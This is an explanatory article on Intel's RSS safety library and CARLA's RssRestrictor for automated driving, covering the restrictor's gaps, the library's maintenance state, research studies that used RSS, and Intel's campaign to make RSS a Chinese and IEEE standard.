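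RssRestrictor targets the lower bound of the permitted acceleration range, which is the hardest braking. With the default values, this is 8 m/s², twice the braking the rules require. An experiment that uses RssRestrictor to measure how much RSS disturbs passengers or traffic may therefore overstate the disturbance.

The restrictor handles sideways limits less well. If the car is drifting towards a neighbour, the restrictor turns the wheels by the angle between the car's direction of travel and the lane. For a drift of 0.4 m/s at 50 km/h, that is less than 2 degrees. The restrictor does not check whether this slows the drift at the required 0.8 m/s². The code's documentation, published by CARLA, describes the method as "only a very rough solution". According to a comment in the code, the car brakes instead when counter-steering is no longer possible, but the function contains no such step.

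The restrictor also never limits the throttle while the car is allowed to accelerate, because the code has only a note where that limit should be. A powerful car can therefore accelerate faster than the 3.5 m/s² used to calculate the safe distance. The restrictor does nothing when the car is in reverse.

A crash in an enforced run is therefore weak evidence against the RSS rules. The researcher should compare the recorded limits with the car's actual acceleration. If the limits required braking in time but the car slowed at less than 4 m/s², the enforcement failed. According to CARLA's documentation, a real automated car could follow the limits more closely by adapting its planned path to them and running a control loop more than a thousand times a second.

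### The condition of the tools

The CARLA team released version 0.9.16 on 16 September 2025 (*CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, 2025), 40 days after Intel archived ad-rss-lib. Anyone can still read and copy the code, but Intel no longer accepts patches and advises those who still need the library to maintain their own copy (a fork). If a new compiler or Python version breaks the build, users have to fix it themselves.

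Moving CARLA to the library's last version would take some programming. PyPI's *ad-rss* page offers version 5.0.0 for Linux and Python 3.10 to 3.13, but installing it does not add RssSensor to CARLA, which has the older library compiled in. Some names have also changed, such as the fields `alphaLon` and `responseTime` in CARLA's code, which are `alpha_lon` and `response_time` in Intel's later documentation. CARLA's RSS code is therefore unlikely to compile against version 5 without changes. Researchers can still use the newer library to run the checks outside CARLA's sensor.

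The RSS checks are less likely to work in CARLA 0.10.0, which moved the simulator to Unreal Engine 5.5 (CARLA team, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, 2024). According to the release notes, CARLA removed RSS from the documentation, but the notes give no reason and don't mention the code. The RSS files are probably still in the code, because CARLA's online source reference includes them. That reference appears to cover the Unreal Engine 5 version, since its *ActorROS2Handler.cpp* uses a folder name from that version.

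It is unclear whether those files still compile and run. CARLA has switched its build tool to CMake, so the commands for the 0.9 series probably do not work unchanged. The new version also uses different software to simulate vehicle physics, so anyone who gets RssRestrictor to compile would need to test its braking again. As of June 2026, CARLA's *LATEST Changes* listed nothing that would restore RSS. The 0.9 series is the safer choice for new experiments.

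## Use in research and in Intel's campaign for an industry standard

A paper about RSS in CARLA need not use Intel's ad-rss-lib, because the safe-distance formulas are short enough for a research group to program itself. *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, by Zhang, Kacem and colleagues from the car-parts supplier ZF and the Technical University of Munich, does use the library, as part of a safety check around a car that learned to drive by trial and error.

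### A safety check around a learned driver

The car had to cross a four-way intersection without signs or lights, under the German rule that traffic from the right goes first. CARLA simulated the car, while the traffic simulator SUMO controlled one to ten other vehicles, which all obeyed the rule. At each step the learner chose to drive at 5 m/s (18 km/h), creep at 1 m/s, or brake to a stop.

The check used only one output from the library, which was whether the situation was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tried using the check in two ways. The first gave the learner a small penalty during training for every step in which it failed to brake in a dangerous situation. The second replaced the learner's action with braking. They trained each version for 20,000 runs and tested it on 2,000 more.

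| Version of the learner | Reached the goal | Collided | Broke the priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 88.6% | 10.9% | 33.3% |
| Rewarded for giving way | 97.1% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| The same, with the RSS penalty | 88.2% | 11.7% | 28.2% |
| The same, with the RSS override | 96.4% | 0% | 4.5% |
| The same, with both | 98.6% | 0% | 2.6% |

The penalty alone made the car four times as likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues explain that the car learned to drive on instead of waiting once it had crossed the stop line, because this let it avoid further penalties. There were no collisions in 2,000 runs with the override, so the true rate in this set-up is probably below 0.15 per cent. The override also made the car somewhat too cautious, and it ran out of time in 3.6 per cent of runs with the override alone and 1.4 per cent of runs with both the override and the penalty.

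The test was easy for an override because a car braking at 4 m/s² stops from 18 km/h in about 3 m, and no other driver took the ego vehicle's right of way. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare the library with a simpler automatic brake. Their results are good evidence for overriding a learned driver, but they do not show whether the override needs the RSS distances.

### Intel's study of hidden road users

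Intel's own researchers used CARLA to work on rule 4, caution where the view is poor, which the library leaves out. Gassmann, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users*, fed the RSS check with vehicles that might be there:

1. A simulated laser scanner measures which parts of the road the ego vehicle can see.
2. The program marks the hidden stretches of each lane.
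3. It places virtual vehicles at the edges of those stretches, with speeds from zero up to, for example, the speed limit.
4. The RSS check treats the virtual vehicles like real ones.

The set-up also removed real road users that the scanner could not detect, which solves the problem of CARLA's perfect input. Gassmann and colleagues do not name ad-rss-lib, but they almost certainly used it, because Bernd Gassmann led the 2019 paper on the library and the set-up passed its results to CARLA's RssRestrictor.

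They compared three sets of values, one from a Chinese standard based on RSS. The last two columns below show the results of the RSS formula for an ego vehicle at 50 km/h, with Intel's suggested values included for comparison.

| Values | Response time | Least and greatest braking | Greatest acceleration | Gap behind a car at the same speed | Distance to a stationary virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
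| Intel's suggestion | 1 s | 4 and 8 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 41 m | 53 m |
| Chinese standard ("conservative") | 0.2 s | 3.6 and 6.1 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² | 15 m | 31 m |
| "Assertive" | 0.1 s | 6.0 and 6.1 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² | 2 m | 18 m |
| "Very assertive" | 0.1 s | 10.5 and 11.0 m/s² | 0 | 2 m | 11 m |

Even the parameter set that Gassmann and colleagues call conservative requires only slightly more than a third of the gap that Intel first suggested. The "very assertive" set assumes that the ego vehicle will brake at 10.5 m/s² or harder, but four of the six cars on Weast's list of measured braking rates cannot brake that hard.

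Gassmann and colleagues found that conservative values, which give larger safe distances, "might even increase utility measures" in some scenarios with a blocked view. This is likely because a car with small safe distances brakes later and harder at the blind spot, then loses time getting back up to speed.

On a motorway, the assumed speed of the virtual vehicles matters more. If the ego vehicle assumes that a stationary car could be behind any bend, it has to slow down for every bend. Gassmann and colleagues therefore analysed highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic, and found that the vehicle in front was at least 20 km/h slower than the one behind in no more than 1.2 per cent of cases. From the same data, they calculated that a car should allow for speeds as low as 87 km/h to cover 99.73 per cent of cases, 68 km/h to cover 99.99 per cent and 20 km/h to cover 99.9999 per cent.

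With the Chinese values, an ego vehicle at 120 km/h needs a distance of about 117 m from a virtual car at 87 km/h, 135 m from one at 68 km/h and 162 m from one at 20 km/h. None of the three speeds covers a broken-down car or the end of a traffic jam. Gassmann and colleagues treat this as a residual risk to weigh against traffic flow, and think that only analysing many critical scenarios can show how to balance the two.

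### Research groups that wrote their own code

In June 2026, Dehler and colleagues at Ulm University wrote their own RSS module to determine when their car may let a remote server plan its path. The module runs on ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots.

The module adds a third state, "guarded", to the usual safe and dangerous ones. While the server is planning, the module first checks the situation with the response time of remote planning, 0.450 s. If that check fails, it repeats the check with the response time of onboard planning plus the time needed to switch back, a total of 0.373 s. If the second check passes, the situation is guarded. The server keeps planning, and the car starts its own planner at a low rate so that it can take over quickly. If the second check also fails, the car takes over at once and carries out the proper response. Starting the onboard planner early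 cut the switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds.

Dehler and colleagues measured the response times by making a dummy object appear in front of the car in 500 simulated runs, and used the 99th percentile. At ten planning cycles a second, the car would exceed that value about once every ten seconds. They accept this because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later, but the RSS proof assumes that the car always responds in time.

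The group ran six simulated scenarios ten times with each of three methods. With the RSS method, the vehicle used the server less than with the group's basic method and spent less time in dangerous situations while the server was planning. Part of this safety gain is to be expected, because the same rules triggered the switch and measured the danger. The paper reports no collision counts, which would have tested the benefit independently.

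Eight drives on public roads followed, and a second car provoked some of the dangerous situations. The situation went from safe to guarded and back seven times, avoiding a needless switch each time. It went from guarded to dangerous six times with the onboard planner ready, and straight from safe to dangerous four times. These jumps may have occurred because the guarded zone is narrow. At 50 km/h, with Intel's suggested acceleration and braking values, it is about 2 m deep for the response times used in simulation and less than 1 m for those used on the road, assuming the same switching time.

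The Ulm group could probably have gotten its guarded state from ad-rss-lib, at least on ordinary lanes, by calling the library twice with different response times. But Intel leaves the conversion of maps and sensor data to the integrator. A group with its own driving software must do that work with or without the library, and implementing the formulas is easier than the conversion.

Other groups work with RSS outside Intel's tools. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, mention the library as earlier work, but built the RSS distances into their own planner for merging traffic and tested it in MATLAB/Simulink, a general engineering package. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, combined RSS with CARLA through a module that changes the target speed and steering angle before the controller turns them into commands, whereas CARLA's own RssRestrictor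 alters the commands afterwards.

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted RSS to account for a car that is about to lose its brakes or steering. In one simulated run, a predictor detected a power failure one second in advance, just as the ego vehicle was about to overtake. With the adapted rules, the car braked at once and stopped in its lane. With the original rules, it started to overtake and had left its lane by the time the power failed.

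RSS is therefore more widely used than the library, so a count of papers on RSS would overstate the use of Intel's code. Without shared code, results are also harder to compare. Two groups can use the same formula and still disagree about which situations are dangerous because they assign cars to lanes or handle intersections differently.

### From a trade fair to a Chinese standard

Intel wanted RSS to become more than a research tool. On 8 January 2019, during the CES technology fair, Intel (2019) announced three advances at once:

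- Valeo, a large European car-parts supplier, agreed to help draft standards, sit on the relevant committees and fund public research on RSS.
- Baidu demonstrated what Intel called the first open-source implementation of RSS, as part of its Apollo driving software.
- China ITS, an industry alliance that writes standards for road transport, approved a proposal to base a safety standard for automated driving on RSS.

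Valeo's promise covered the rules and their standardisation, but did not commit it to running ad-rss-lib. Baidu's step did involve software, and Intel presented it as proof that RSS was useful "with or without Mobileye technology or support". According to Lin and colleagues, however, the developers of ad-rss-lib combined their library with Apollo. If Baidu's demonstration ran that library, it showed that a company could use RSS without buying Mobileye's products, but not that it could do so without Intel's code.

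The Chinese proposal went furthest. Intel chaired the working group, whose members included Tsinghua University, Tongji University, the mapping company Autonavi and the Research Institute of Highway. The group was asked to define safety thresholds, dangerous situations and proper responses for Chinese traffic. The alliance then approved the standard as number 0116-2019. According to Mobileye, the standard bases its minimum safe distance, definition of a dangerous situation and proper response on RSS.

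Intel also presented the library to regulators. In a talk at a workshop of NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, Weast announced the library and proposed RSS as a "technology neutral" benchmark for judging automated cars. He said Intel was talking to customers and competitors, supporting RSS research centres at universities in the United States, China and Europe, and using RSS in its own test fleet.

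### What IEEE 2846 asks for

The international effort took place at the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. Weast chaired the working group for the project, P2846. According to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the project was titled "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision-Making", and Intel was to contribute RSS to get the work started. Readers could expect from the title that the standard would prescribe one model, most obviously RSS.

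The standard that IEEE published in 2022 is more modest. It covers the assumptions used in safety models but does not prescribe a model. Gassmann and colleagues describe it as a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable behaviors of other road users" that developers must consider. One such assumption is how hard the car ahead might brake. IEEE normally keeps a standard active for ten years, so this one should still be active in 2026.

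Both RSS and competing approaches need such assumptions. Hoffmann and colleagues describe one alternative that predicts every place other road users could reach and checks whether the planned path crosses any of them. This prediction also depends on how fast others might accelerate or turn. A developer can therefore follow IEEE 2846 without using RSS or ad-rss-lib.

The standard did not settle the argument over RSS values either. Gassmann and colleagues cite it but still list the choice between conservative and assertive values as one the developer has to make.

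### Who gains from an open model

Intel argues for openness on the grounds that nobody should have to take a safety model on trust. A rival can download the library, run it in CARLA with its own planner and see where the rules interfere with it. A regulator can run the same test with different parameter values. Nvidia, which competes with Intel in chips for automated cars, did not disclose the source code of its own safety model, the Safety Force Field, so anyone who wanted to test that model in CARLA had to program it first.

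Mobileye made a similar case for the rules themselves. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to crash types catalogued by the US road safety agency, names discussion as one of the aims of RSS. Mobileye also argues that transparency would earn the public's trust.

Publishing the model did lead to scrutiny. A study of the published model corrected the distance formula for cases where the rear car has better brakes, although Intel supported the study and Weast co-wrote it.

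An obvious objection to Intel's campaign is that Mobileye sold the kind of system the standard would apply to, and Intel or its staff chaired both working groups. A company that has designed its cars around RSS has little to change if RSS becomes the norm, while a competitor with a different safety model may have to rebuild it or prove it equivalent. RSS also determines who caused a crash, so the seller of a self-driving system has a direct interest in where the thresholds are set. Free code does little to address these concerns, because being able to read the formula doesn't give outsiders a vote on which version becomes binding.

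Hasuo, an academic who has worked on the logic of RSS, notes that Mobileye and Intel tend to emphasise the "ideological aspects" of RSS when they present it to non-experts, but he does not accuse them of seeking a commercial advantage.

The objection is stronger against the Chinese standard than against the IEEE one. The Chinese alliance built its standard on Intel's model, in a group that Intel led. Weast chaired the IEEE group, but its standard is about assumptions, which gives Mobileye much less of a head start.

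### The library's own influence

Intel meant the library to help its campaign for an industry standard. The 2019 paper on the library has "standardization" in its title, Weast co-wrote it, and Intel asks everyone who uses the library in a publication to cite the paper.

There is good evidence that RSS influenced the Chinese standard, although it comes from Intel and Mobileye, which both had an interest in saying so. Neither company says the library played a part. The standard's drafters did not need the code, because the concepts they adopted were all in Mobileye's 2017 paper. For IEEE 2846, the documented contribution is again RSS rather than the library. Intel released the library in the same years as both projects, but that is weak evidence that it affected them.

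In the clearest case linking a standard to Intel's RSS tools, the Chinese alliance settled on a set of values before Intel's researchers tried them out in CARLA.
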